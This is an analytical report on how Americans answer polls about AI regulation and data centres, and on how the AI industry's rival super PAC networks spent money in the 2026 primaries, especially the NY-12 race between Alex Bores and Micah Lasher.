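FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes an Ipsos poll that tested whether supporters of a local data centre would still support it if it cost local households money. At $5 a month, nearly a third changed their minds. At $50 a month, only a third still supported it. The pollsters tested this only on supporters, so the result does not show how many opponents would accept a data centre that lowered their bills.

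### Why agreement does not mean votes

Salience is how much an issue weighs in a person's vote. Two polls suggest that an issue can have low salience even when people have strong opinions about it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent. But when AP-NORC asked people in December 2025 to name five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026, only 3% mentioned anything to do with technology, AI or social media, according to *What the public really thinks about AI*.

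The Fox question names the issue, and people can call it urgent while saying the same of 20 others. An open question requires people to think of the issue themselves and choose it over others. The two polls were five months apart, and AI became more prominent in that time, but a real change in opinion cannot explain most of the gap between 3% and 77%.

In a Navigator survey from December 2025, about 60% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) presented this as one of the few issues with similar support in both parties. But when respondents picked five priorities from a list, 7% included AI. In an AP-NORC poll the same month, which asked for priorities without offering a list, only 3% named AI or social media.

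By October 2026, 21% of Navigator's respondents put AI among their top five issues, about as many as chose crime or taxes. Inflation and the cost of living were still far ahead at 61%, followed by jobs and the economy at 44% and health care at 41%.

An issue that few voters prioritize can still decide a close primary. Suppose 3% of the voters in an 80,000-vote primary, or 2,400 people, choose mainly on AI. If 80% of them back the candidate with the stronger AI record, she gains 1,440 votes on her rival compared with an even split, or 1.8 percentage points. That would be enough to win a very close race but not to overcome a four-point deficit. The effect also depends on the candidates differing on AI. If both promise strict rules, these voters may divide evenly and give neither candidate an advantage, however much they care about the issue.

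The November 2026 exit polls started a new argument about how much AI data centres mattered to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) made a stronger claim in its headline. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) argued the opposite, that the election was about affordability and data centres were the part of that issue voters could see.

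Lundry's interpretation fits the other polls better. A voter can call several issues a major factor, so "more than half" could do so for data centres even if the issue ranks well below prices. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so for them, at least, the issue did not override party loyalty. But if Lundry is right, a salience poll can miss some of AI's influence, because a person who is angry about a power bill and blames a data centre will probably tell a pollster that her top issue is the cost of living.

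### How questions and sponsors move the numbers

Support for regulation is lower when pollsters mention a drawback. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk: letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or imposing strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead. Of those voters, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict rules, and 23% were not sure. Concern about limited regulation therefore led by 10 points, whereas in Annenberg's poll from the same weeks, "too little" regulation led "too much" by 57.

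The usual party pattern also disappeared, with 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats choosing limited regulation as the bigger risk. This is good news for Leading the Future, whose leaders make the argument about China, but it is only a modest success because more voters chose the side of the question that didn't include that argument.

A 2025 survey by Gallup and SCSP, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, found that Americans favoured advancing AI while keeping rules for safety. Majorities supported government regulation and independent testing. A question that forces respondents to choose between safety and leadership in AI is useful for predicting how voters will react to a campaign ad, but less useful for finding out what law they would like.

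The number and strength of the answer options matter too. In the Ipsos poll that FiftyPlusOne described, 50% wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI and 41% wanted it to have a minor one. An advocate for regulation could accurately report that 91% want government oversight, while an opponent could accurately report that only half want the government to have a major role.

Agree-or-disagree questions have a different problem, which is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 21% must have agreed with both statements. Those answers are consistent, since AI could easily do both.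 But a group that published only the first figure would make the public look much more hostile to AI than it is. In the same survey, more people expected AI to improve the average person's life (45.4%) than to worsen it (34.9%).

Advocacy groups often choose a poll's wording or which of its results to publish. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from Public Citizen, a consumer group that supports regulation, reports that 76% of voters prefer a local candidate who would regulate AI "because the risks it poses are so large". That phrase gives respondents a reason to choose one side and includes a claim about AI that they may not have believed before. The memo also reports that 77% want the government to do more to regulate AI, which is close to Quinnipiac's 74%, so the general finding of support for regulation holds up. But the result about candidates gives a campaign little evidence of how people would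 vote once an opponent had replied.

Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, publicised an exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage with battleground voters on AI data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In September, a poll by AP-NORC, a neutral pollster, had given Democrats only a two-point advantage on AI in general. Both results could be right, because data centres are a narrower subject and the polls surveyed different people. CBS also found that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic. But Climate Power had an interest in telling Democrats that the issue wins elections.

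Wording can also matter in actual votes. Lundry found that the side in favour of restricting data centres averaged 76% in local ballot measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in those that did not, although the measures also differed in what they proposed.

### Choosing a campaign argument

A candidate who supports AI safety laws could justify them by talking about extinction, jobs, children or power bills, and might build the campaign around whichever worries people most. In Navigator's October survey, people chose their top two concerns from a list. Safety and security came first with 44%, ahead of the economy and the effects on society, which tied at 35%.

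That ranking tells us little about how much voters worry about extinction, because the "safety and security" option combined AI threatening humanity with cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons. Someone worried only about scams would have chosen it too. More importantly, the most common worry may not be the one that changes votes. If nearly everyone already thinks AI will destroy jobs, another ad about job losses may have little effect, while a less familiar argument might persuade more people or put them off.

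A randomised message test directly measures how arguments affect the way people say they would vote. Researchers randomly assign people to see one of several arguments or, in a control group, nothing relevant. They then ask everyone how they would vote. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the arguments.

Testing which arguments persuade voters requires a large sample. If a poll of 1,000 people tests four arguments and a control, each group has 200 people. When support is near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 10 points. The poll would probably miss a five-point difference between two arguments, which would be large in a primary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group, or 49,000 in all.

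A good test would also show people the other side's reply. Answers to Napolitan's question about China suggest how much a single counter-argument can reduce support for a policy that looks overwhelmingly popular when people are asked about it alone. The test should measure support for particular policies as well as the vote.

### Two meanings of losing control

People who campaign for AI safety disagree about what voters mean when they agree that "we could lose control" of AI. Some canvassers came away believing voters were ready to discuss machines escaping human control. Sceptics reply that most voters instead mean that companies, employers and governments use AI on them without giving them a say. A voter who thinks this way would say she lost control as soon as her employer started screening job applications with AI, even if the software worked exactly as intended.

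The polls on human survival support the canvassers. Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems threatening human survival, so the 73% who were concerned are unlikely to have been complaining about employers. CBS found that most Americans worry about models acting on their own, which is even closer to what AI safety researchers mean by AI risk.

But distrust of companies is at least as widespread. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In its March poll, only 5% thought that the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 47% thought they did not, and 46% didn't know enough to say. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reported that voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country than big government, by 52% to 47%. In 2019 they had chosen government by 58%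 to 35%.

Quinnipiac's September poll came closest to testing the two views against each other. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. This is evidence against the idea that most voters share the AI safety movement's main fear, though a third of the public is a large minority. It doesn't quite support the sceptics either, because "humans" could mean terrorists or scammers as well as companies.

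AP-NORC's question about control is harder to interpret. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The article mentions the risk of powerful models evading control just before this finding, but the voters Ortutay and Sanders interviewed had other worries. A truck driver in Minnesota was afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. A science teacher in Utah objected that the government would "allow these companies to do whatever they want".

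"Human control" could also mean that a person should make the important decisions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision unsupervised on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. People can hold that view without expecting AI to escape human control.

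Pollsters could cheaply clarify much of what voters mean by "losing control of AI" if they asked people to describe in their own words what it would look like. They could also ask half the sample about AI systems that disobey the companies that built them, and the other half about companies using AI in ways the public cannot influence.

What voters fear about AI affects which laws they want from the candidates they elect. Voters who fear rogue machines have a reason to want the incident reports and safety frameworks in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Voters who fear companies might prefer limits on layoffs, automated hiring or data centres, and could feel cheated by a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents. Independent testing could satisfy both groups, since it would check for dangerous models and stop companies from judging their own safety. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86%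 supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development.

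## The first primaries with AI money, March to June 2026

Most of the ads that the two AI networks bought in the first primaries of 2026 did not mention AI. They praised or attacked candidates over Trump, health care and other familiar subjects. Transformer reported that AI super PACs had spent $11.7 million on the 2026 elections by early April, about $8.2 million from the side that wants light regulation and $3.6 million from the side that wants more safeguards. Most of the candidates they supported won, but some were incumbents or had a clear lead before the money arrived.

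### Texas

Retirements and new district lines left Texas with many open seats, and American Mission, Leading the Future's committee for Republican races, concentrated on those. Chris Gober, whose ad had presented him as an ally of Trump, received the most help, about $747,000 by late February. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. He won the nomination to succeed the retiring Michael McCaul.

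Gober's race is one of those the network can more plausibly claim to have influenced. The field was crowded and had no incumbent, and advertising tends to matter most when voters don't know the candidates. But other people paid for the rest of his ads, and Gober, a former chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, could probably have found more donors if he had needed them.

American Mission also spent about $511,000 on ads for Jessica Steinmann, who won the nomination in the 8th district. On her website, she called for fewer regulations to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. The ad promised only that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable. In the new 32nd district, the committee spent almost $130,000 on Jace Yarbrough, who wanted more domestic energy production to power AI. He came first in March and became the nominee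 when the runner-up withdrew from the runoff.

The committee took less of a risk with Tom Sell, a businessman running for an open seat around Lubbock. It stayed out of the first round, in which he won 40% of the vote, more than twice any opponent's share. It then spent about $579,000 supporting him in the first weeks of the runoff. He was clearly the favourite by then, so a win would be poor evidence that the ads worked.

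Public First's committees supported other candidates in Texas, whose positions on AI were not always easy to tell apart from those of Leading the Future's candidates. Alex Mealer, for example, a Republican who got about $234,000 of support, wanted uniform national rules that included safeguards but allowed innovation. She promised to help write into law Trump's AI framework, which urged Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens".

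Carlos De La Cruz, another Republican, was a clearer match because his website called for stronger export controls on chips and better security at AI labs. Defending Our Values spent almost $480,000 on him before the March vote, which sent him to a runoff. KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* later put the total at $1.5 million.

Among the Texas candidates, two Democrats, Colin Allred and Julie Johnson, argued most directly about AI. Both wanted federal rules, and Allred wanted them to leave state AI laws in force. The super PAC Jobs and Democracy spent close to $150,000 supporting Allred, though he was already fairly well known as a former congressman. Johnson, who had succeeded him in the House, objected to a chatbot on his website that took the form of his puppy and ran on Anthropic's Claude. She said it was spreading misinformation about his record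 and endorsements. Allred said it had helped people find out how to vote during confusion at the polls in Dallas County. He won the May runoff, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described him in July as seeking a comeback in the autumn.

Political scientists interviewed by the Tribune disagreed about what the money would achieve. Paul Jorgensen of the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley thought it would "absolutely" influence Congress's decisions on AI. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas at Austin thought the super PACs were choosing candidates who already agreed with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." Roberts's account fits the Texas races well, since the AI positions on the candidates' websites mostly suited their backers. If he is right, the money can still change policy by changing who wins, but a vote in Congress by Gober or Steinmann that suited their backers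 would not show that the money had changed anyone's mind.

### A one-point race in North Carolina

North Carolina voted on the same day as Texas. In its 4th district, Public First supported Valerie Foushee, the Democratic incumbent, whom Sam Bankman-Fried's committee had backed in 2022. She led her challenger by one percentage point the next morning, and Transformer lists her as the winner.

If one voter in 200 had switched from Foushee to the challenger, the two would have tied. Even a small effect from Public First's spending could therefore have saved her seat, and the network has a stronger claim to have decided this race than its other spring victories. But anything else that helped her a little, including being the incumbent, could also have made the difference.

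The result can hardly be called a victory for AI safety as an issue. Foushee was an incumbent, and nearly half the voters wanted to replace her. Outside money may also have put some voters off, as Carrick Flynn's supporters suspected it had in Oregon.

### Illinois

Two weeks later, Illinois held Democratic primaries for an unusual number of open seats. Think Big, Leading the Future's committee for Democratic races, supported two former members of Congress, Melissa Bean in the 8th district and Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd. Its ads highlighted their past votes for the Affordable Care Act, according to Duong (2026), a researcher at the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform. Bean won and Jackson lost.

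The two candidates had the same backer, similar ads and similar experience, so an explanation may lie in their differences. Jackson had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* that Public First's committee Jobs and Democracy also spent about $1 million attacking him, roughly as much as Think Big spent supporting him. Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner, won. Public First got the result it wanted, but a candidate with a fraud conviction might well have lost even without the attacks.

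In the 7th district, La Shawn Ford won even though he had supported state laws to regulate both AI and crypto. The crypto super PAC Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against him, and at least four other groups spent money against him or for his opponents. His win is good evidence that a state legislator with a record of regulating technology can win despite expensive attacks. It is weaker evidence about the AI industry's money, because the attack Brown describes came from crypto.

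According to the headline on Brown's article, AI and crypto "mostly lost" in Illinois. That is fair to crypto, which accounted for most of the $20 million and failed to stop either Ford or Juliana Stratton, the Senate candidate. Think Big, however, won one race and lost one.

AI policy got little attention in these races. The ads only occasionally alluded to the industries that had paid for them, although the outside spending caused disputes. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, said that people were wary of the technology but "don't know what to think yet". He also thought it was unclear to voters which positions on AI and crypto were progressive and which were moderate. Praising a candidate's old health care vote was simpler than attacking an AI record, because the attack would first have had to explain to Democrats why they should dislike that record.

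### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for the House seat that Nancy Pelosi had held for nearly 40 years. He entered the race in October 2025, before she announced her retirement. According to Mission Local (2026), he was worried by the large crowd at the campaign launch of Saikat Chakrabarti, a very wealthy former congressional aide.

California puts candidates of all parties in one primary, and the top two advance to November. On June 2, Wiener came first, as expected, with 41.3% in the early count that Mission Local reported. Connie Chan, a city supervisor, had 28%, and Chakrabarti finished third with 18%. Axios' *What millions couldn't buy in California's two biggest races* (2026) reported that Chakrabarti had put $10 million of his own money into the campaign. He still missed the top two, so Wiener's financial advantage probably doesn't fully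 explain his success.

After the June primary, Chan would have needed about 71% of the voters who had chosen someone else (22 of the remaining 31 percentage points) to beat Wiener in November, assuming the same people voted again and both candidates kept their supporters. She had Pelosi's endorsement, but Wiener led the polls throughout, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). He won in November, and Chan conceded the next day.

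*Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) attributed the result to those three advantages. Campaign filings showed at least $18 million spent in support of Wiener and $5 million in support of Chan. Wiener had represented San Franciscans since 2011, first as a supervisor and then as a state senator, and was well known for his work on housing and LGBTQ rights. *Maps* (Waldron, 2026) found that he won by large margins in the parts of the city where many people voted.

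AI was one of many issues in the race, and KQED named it alongside affordability and war overseas. Gaza caused trouble for Wiener in particular. He concluded, as did his two main rivals, that Israel had committed genocide, and The Jerusalem Post reported that he lost his leadership role in the state legislature's Jewish caucus as a result. Just before the primary, disputed reports claimed that pro-Israel groups were secretly funding Chan.

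Wiener's critics on the left tied him to the technology industry. *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026), published by the local news site 48 Hills, called him a "corporate Democrat" with tech and real estate behind him, even though the tech industry had lobbied hard to kill his best-known AI bill. But people in tech disagree about AI regulation, and some of them probably liked his efforts to get more housing built. San Franciscans who distrusted tech companies could therefore hear Wiener described as either the industry's regulator or its ally.

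During the general election, his campaign launched a satirical chatbot that impersonated Chan, then took it down after it made remarks including a joke about her accent. The mistake was embarrassing because he was known as a legislator who wanted AI developers to be careful about what they release.

Leading the Future may have left Wiener alone because he was a strong favourite. Attacking a candidate who then won easily would do little to frighten other legislators, and might encourage them. Whatever the reason, his race did not test whether the author of an AI safety bill could survive a large attack from the AI industry, though it did show that the industry's home city would elect him. He would very likely have won without either bill, given his lead, his money and his years in office, so there is no good reason to think his AI record decided the election.

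### Doug Fiefia and the Utah upsets

Doug Fiefia, who had defied the White House over his transparency bill, had more to lose from his position on AI because he was challenging a sitting state senator, Daniel McCay, in the June 23 Republican primary. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and won, with 69% of the vote to McCay's 31% (5,067 to 2,268) in an incomplete count reported by the Daily Herald.

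McCay gave The Salt Lake Tribune a different explanation for the result (*Utah voters have felt ignored for years*, 2026). He said that people were upset about the price of petrol, food and housing, and that dozens of incumbents in Republican states had lost primaries in recent weeks. As a defeated politician, he had an obvious reason to blame the national mood, but Utah voters also removed Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate, that day.

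Someone interviewed by News From The States (2026) called Adams the first significant conservative Republican "casualty of the data center issue". Anger about data centres may have helped Fiefia too, even though his bill was about transparency from AI developers. However, Congressman Blake Moore's primary on the same day suggests that data centres were not decisive everywhere. Axios reported that his challenger, Karianne Lisonbee, tried to make a central issue of his position on Stratos, a huge proposed data centre. Moore won without opposing the project. He had stressed its importance for national security and said that local communities should have a say over water.

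AI can hardly have been the main reason Fiefia won by so much, given how few voters treated it as a priority. But Republican primary voters could have punished him for defying a Republican White House, and too few did to defeat him. His win is therefore better evidence than Wiener's about the risks of supporting AI safety laws, though it comes from only one state Senate district with a small turnout.

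The two networks also spent more than $1.3 million on Utah's congressional primaries, according to Deseret News (2026). Defending Our Values spent nearly $880,000 of that on ads for Celeste Maloy, a Republican incumbent. She had been chief legal counsel to Chris Stewart, the former congressman who runs the committee, and that connection may explain the choice as much as her AI record does. Think Big spent $450,000 on Ben McAdams, the last Democrat to represent Utah in Congress. Both won, and Romero (2026) described Maloy's victory as clear.

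### Win rates with and without the favourites

Backing safe favourites inflated Fairshake's win rate. The table tests whether it did the same for the two AI networks. It covers the House primaries described above that ended without a runoff, plus two in New York. It leaves out runoffs because a committee that spends on one has already seen the first-round result, as American Mission had with Sell.

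Incumbents seeking renomination count as favourites, because anyone could identify them before the first ad ran. All the other races had no incumbent from the party and count as contested. A candidate's defeat counts as a success for a network that opposed them. The two New York races are Alex Bores against Micah Lasher, in which the networks took opposite sides, and Ritchie Torres's renomination. Think Big and two crypto committees together spent $2.8 million supporting Torres, according to Duong.

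| Type of race | Leading the Future's successes | Public First's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites | 1 of 1 (Torres) | 2 of 2 (Foushee, Maloy) |
| Contested | 6 of 7 (for Gober, Steinmann, Yarbrough, Bean and McAdams, and against Bores; failed with Jackson) | 1 of 2 (against Jackson; failed with Bores) |
| All | 7 of 8, or 88% | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Without favourites | 86% | 50% |

Excluding the favourites cuts Public First's success rate from 75% to 50% but barely changes Leading the Future's. Neither figure is very reliable with so few races. If Jackson had won his primary, Public First would have won neither of its two contested races and Leading the Future would have won all of its.

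The success rates also depend on which candidates count as favourites. One could reasonably include Bean and McAdams, who had been in Congress before. But so had Jackson, and removing all three from the contested group would raise Leading the Future's rate there to 4 of 4. Foushee was a favourite as an incumbent but nearly lost, and moving her to the contested group would raise Public First's rate there from 50% to 67%. It is better to leave her among the favourites, because the spending may have affected how close the race was. A definition based on the final margin would partly sort races by whether the ads had worked.

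These races are also unlikely to be typical of all the races the networks entered, since journalists pay more attention to close or expensive contests. Leading the Future had supported candidates in nearly 30 races by late June, according to Axios. Duong found that the AI and crypto networks often backed candidates who were already likely to win. In KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026), analysts attributed most of the wins by tech-funded super PACs in California to their support for Democrats in safe districts.

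If Leading the Future was active in 28 races, and the 20 missing from the table were all easy wins for favourites, it could truthfully advertise 27 successes in 28 races, or 96%, compared with 86% in the contested ones. As with Fairshake, even the lower figure would not measure influence, which would require good estimates of each candidate's chances before the network spent its money. Polls of House primaries are often too scarce for that, and any poll taken after a super PAC announces its support may already reflect the effect of that support.

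## The New York primary of June 2026: money and messages

Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary in NY-12 on June 23, 2026, with 41,940 votes (38.9%) to Alex Bores's 37,637 (34.9%). Leading the Future had spent about $8.1 million attacking Bores, while Public First and other groups had spent more than twice as much supporting him. Both candidates had backed the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, so voters in the most expensive primary fight between the two AI networks were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of AI regulation.

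### An open seat in Manhattan

Jerry Nadler, who had served in the House since 1992, announced on September 2, 2025, that he would retire. The collapse of Joe Biden's 2024 campaign had convinced him that a younger politician should represent the district. Safe seats like his rarely open up, and many Democrats entered the race. By the following spring, four led the field.

Lasher, a first-term member of the state Assembly from the Upper West Side, had worked for both Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Both men and many of the district's influential Democratic clubs endorsed him, Nichols reported in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (2026). Bores, in his second term, represented part of the Upper East Side and had once been a data scientist at Palantir. Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, had a large following on social media. George Conway, a former Republican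 lawyer, promised to serve a single term and spend it trying to impeach Donald Trump.

The candidates agreed on most issues. When a reporter for The New Yorker asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher differed, he could not think of one. The journalist Ron Kampeas, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)*, observed that many candidates were using personal stories to stand out.

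The two assemblymen differed more clearly in geography than in policy. In 2022, redistricting forced Nadler, from the West Side, to run against Carolyn Maloney, who represented the East Side, and Nadler won. In 2026, Nadler endorsed Lasher and Maloney endorsed Bores, so the primary partly repeated the 2022 race, and Lasher had the base that had won it.

Lasher also had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul, the Manhattan borough president, the city comptroller and two candidates who had dropped out, Erik Bottcher and Liam Elkind. Bores had the support of most of the large unions, including the United Federation of Teachers and the state AFL-CIO. Nancy Pelosi endorsed Schlossberg, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani did not endorse anyone.

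### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, the network called this payback for his work on the RAISE Act, which Hochul had not yet signed. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, said the network's donors wanted Congress to think that regulating them would bring "complete political destruction", as Janssen reported in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026).

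A super PAC that wants to frighten other legislators needs its target to lose, and Bores may have looked likely to lose. He had little name recognition in a crowded field, and a poll in early February put him at 9%. If he had lost badly, Leading the Future could have taken the credit whether or not its ads had made any difference.

The district was a much less obvious choice. Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, called it an odd place for Trump-friendly donors to spend money because its voters are so liberal (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). Few Manhattan Democrats would think less of a candidate because Trump's donors disliked him, and Bores brought up those donors constantly.

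The network had opposed Bores's original bill but went along with the version Hochul signed, according to Brown and colleagues, although it still described his views as extreme. Since it had largely accepted the law by the time of the vote, its $8 million in spending against him makes little sense except as a warning to other legislators or a way to keep him from writing a stricter federal law.

The early advertising warned about a patchwork of state rules. Bores also faced attacks over his years at Palantir, a data company that worked with the first Trump administration on immigration enforcement. He replied that he had quit because of that work. Leading the Future's donors included Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, so Democrats who disliked the company had at least as much reason to distrust the group as to distrust Bores.

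### How the spending grew

The attacks drew little organised response for the first two months. Public First's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy, entered the race in February with $450,000, after Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, then pledged about $3.5 million to support Bores. He said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples" of candidates who wanted regulation, although OpenAI's president, not the company, had donated to Leading the Future. Two more committees, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, bought ads for Bores. Guardrails Alliance, a new group backed by unions and tech workers, promised $250,000 shortly before the vote.

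The table shows how the totals grew. The final row comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), published three days after the primary.

| Date, 2026 | For Bores | Against Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $0.45 million | $1.1 million | Bloomberg Government |
| Early June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million | Transformer |
| June 17 | Over $10 million, plus Larsen's pledge | $7.6 million | Brown and colleagues |
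| After the vote | $19 million | $8 million | Rogelberg |

About 70% of the money for Bores and almost half the money against him arrived in roughly the last three weeks. This makes the effect of the spending harder to study, because the last public poll dates from mid-May.

### Why the totals for Bores differ

Reported spending on Bores's side ranged from $12 million to $21 million, mainly because news reports counted different committees. The smaller figures cover only Public First. On the eve of the vote, NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* put Public First's spending at roughly $12 million. Citation Needed later listed $13.2 million and Transformer $15.0 million.

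Transformer's figure plus Larsen's $3.5 million and the $0.6 million that Dream NYC had spent by early June comes to $19.1 million, close to Rogelberg's total. Leading the Future claimed $21 million "across 5 dark-money super PACs" in a statement to Janssen. It had reason to give a large number, because it was defending its own spending as a response to Anthropic's. "Dark-money" is partly fair, because most of Public First's share came through its nonprofit.

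Some other published totals are easy to misread because they combine spending for and against Bores. Citation Needed's $13.2 million for Bores and the $8.1 million against him add up to $21.3 million, the figure Sledge gave for the two networks. If Transformer's figure of $15.0 million for Bores is right, the two networks spent about $23 million, which matches the total WYSU reported. Rogelberg's $27 million also includes spending by the other committees that supported Bores.

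These totals exclude the $10 million that Bloomberg contributed to support Lasher. With it, outside spending reached about $37 million, and smaller groups probably took the total past $40 million. The candidates had raised less than $18 million between them by June 3.

About $19 million was spent on Bores's side, and about $18 million helped Lasher, the rival he had to beat. Lasher's total combines Bloomberg's $10 million with the $8.1 million of attacks on Bores. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but that ratio leaves out Bloomberg's money. The comparison with Lasher is rough, since the attacks on Bores could also have sent voters to Schlossberg or Conway.

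Bores's campaign had raised $3.7 million by June 3, about a fifth of what outside groups eventually spent for him. He therefore did not control most of the advertising in his favour.

### What voters heard

By June, the candidates were arguing more about who was funding each campaign than about what AI laws should contain. Izaguirre's *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (2026) describes a televised debate among four of them on June 4. Lasher said that Bores told "half the story" by complaining about one AI company's money while accepting help from Anthropic and a crypto billionaire. Schlossberg claimed that the regulation Bores proposed would be "a dream come true" for tech companies. In another debate that month, he called Bores "in the pocket of big tech".

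Bores answered that "the Trump disinformation is coming from inside the party". When he tried to respond to another attack, the broadcast cut to five commercials, three of which were about him. The first, from Leading the Future's committee Think Big, said corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In the second, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that Trump's megadonors had built to destroy Bores. The third presented him as a champion of working people.

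Both sides gave simplified accounts of the funding. Lasher spoke as if Anthropic itself were spending money to elect Bores, although the company later said its gifts could not pay for campaigns. Axios reported that Public First's main super PAC raised about $3.4 million from April to June, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy. An earlier transfer brought the super PAC's contribution to about $4 million for the first half of the year, roughly a quarter of Transformer's count of Public First's spending for Bores. Most of the rest came from the nonprofit.

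Brad Carson, who leads Public First, told Brown and colleagues that the nonprofit had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. He did not name the organisations, so voters could not check the claim. He described the race as two philosophical movements "fighting it out", each with wealthy supporters.

The attack on Bores's backers was hard for him to answer. His main argument was that powerful companies feared him, but the ads making that argument cost so much that his opponents could say powerful companies backed him too. He usually replied by pointing to his record, which was reasonable because he had written the RAISE Act before any of this money arrived. But that reply took longer to explain than the charge that he was "bought and sold".

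### What the polls can and cannot show

The table lists ten polls of the primary and the final result. Firms that work for Democrats conducted all of the polls except Emerson College's.

| Pollster | Dates, 2026 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman | February 4–9 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| Schoen Cooperman | February 22–25 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
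| Public Policy Polling | February 26–27 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| GQR | February 25–March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Hart Research | March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 31% |
| Honan Strategy Group | April 16–22 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| Hart Research | May 6–9 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| GQR | May 12–14 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | not given |
| Tavern Research | May 11–15 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
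| Emerson College | May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| Result | June 23 | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% | |

Results varied too much between pollsters for the table to show a single trend. In the last week of February, two polls put Bores at 11% and a third put him at 20%. Campaigns also had reasons to publish polls that suited them. In May, Conway's campaign and a pro-Bores super PAC both circulated internal polls that showed Bores narrowly ahead.

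Comparing polls from the same firm is safer than comparing across firms. In Hart Research's polls, Bores rose two points between March and May, Lasher rose six, and Schlossberg fell five. In GQR's polls, Bores rose 15 points and Lasher rose 12, but the May poll reported no undecided voters, which inflates both increases. Schlossberg's early lead disappeared in both firms' polls.

Emerson's poll, the last in the table, had Lasher ahead by two points. With 425 respondents, the margin of error on that lead was about six points, so Bores could have been tied or ahead. Lasher won by four points. Both men gained heavily as undecided voters made up their minds, but the ratio of Lasher's share to Bores's barely changed, from 1.10 in the poll to 1.11 in the June vote.

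So the balance between them ended up about where Emerson had found it five weeks earlier, although most of the advertising and all the televised debates came in between. The late ads may have done very little, or each side's ads may have worked and cancelled the other's out, and the polls fit both explanations equally well.

### The count

Early returns on election night were close, but Lasher soon pulled away, and the Associated Press called the race shortly after 10 p.m., according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. With 94% of ballot scanners reporting, he led 39.04% to 35.01%, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). The full count of 107,890 votes barely changed the gap.

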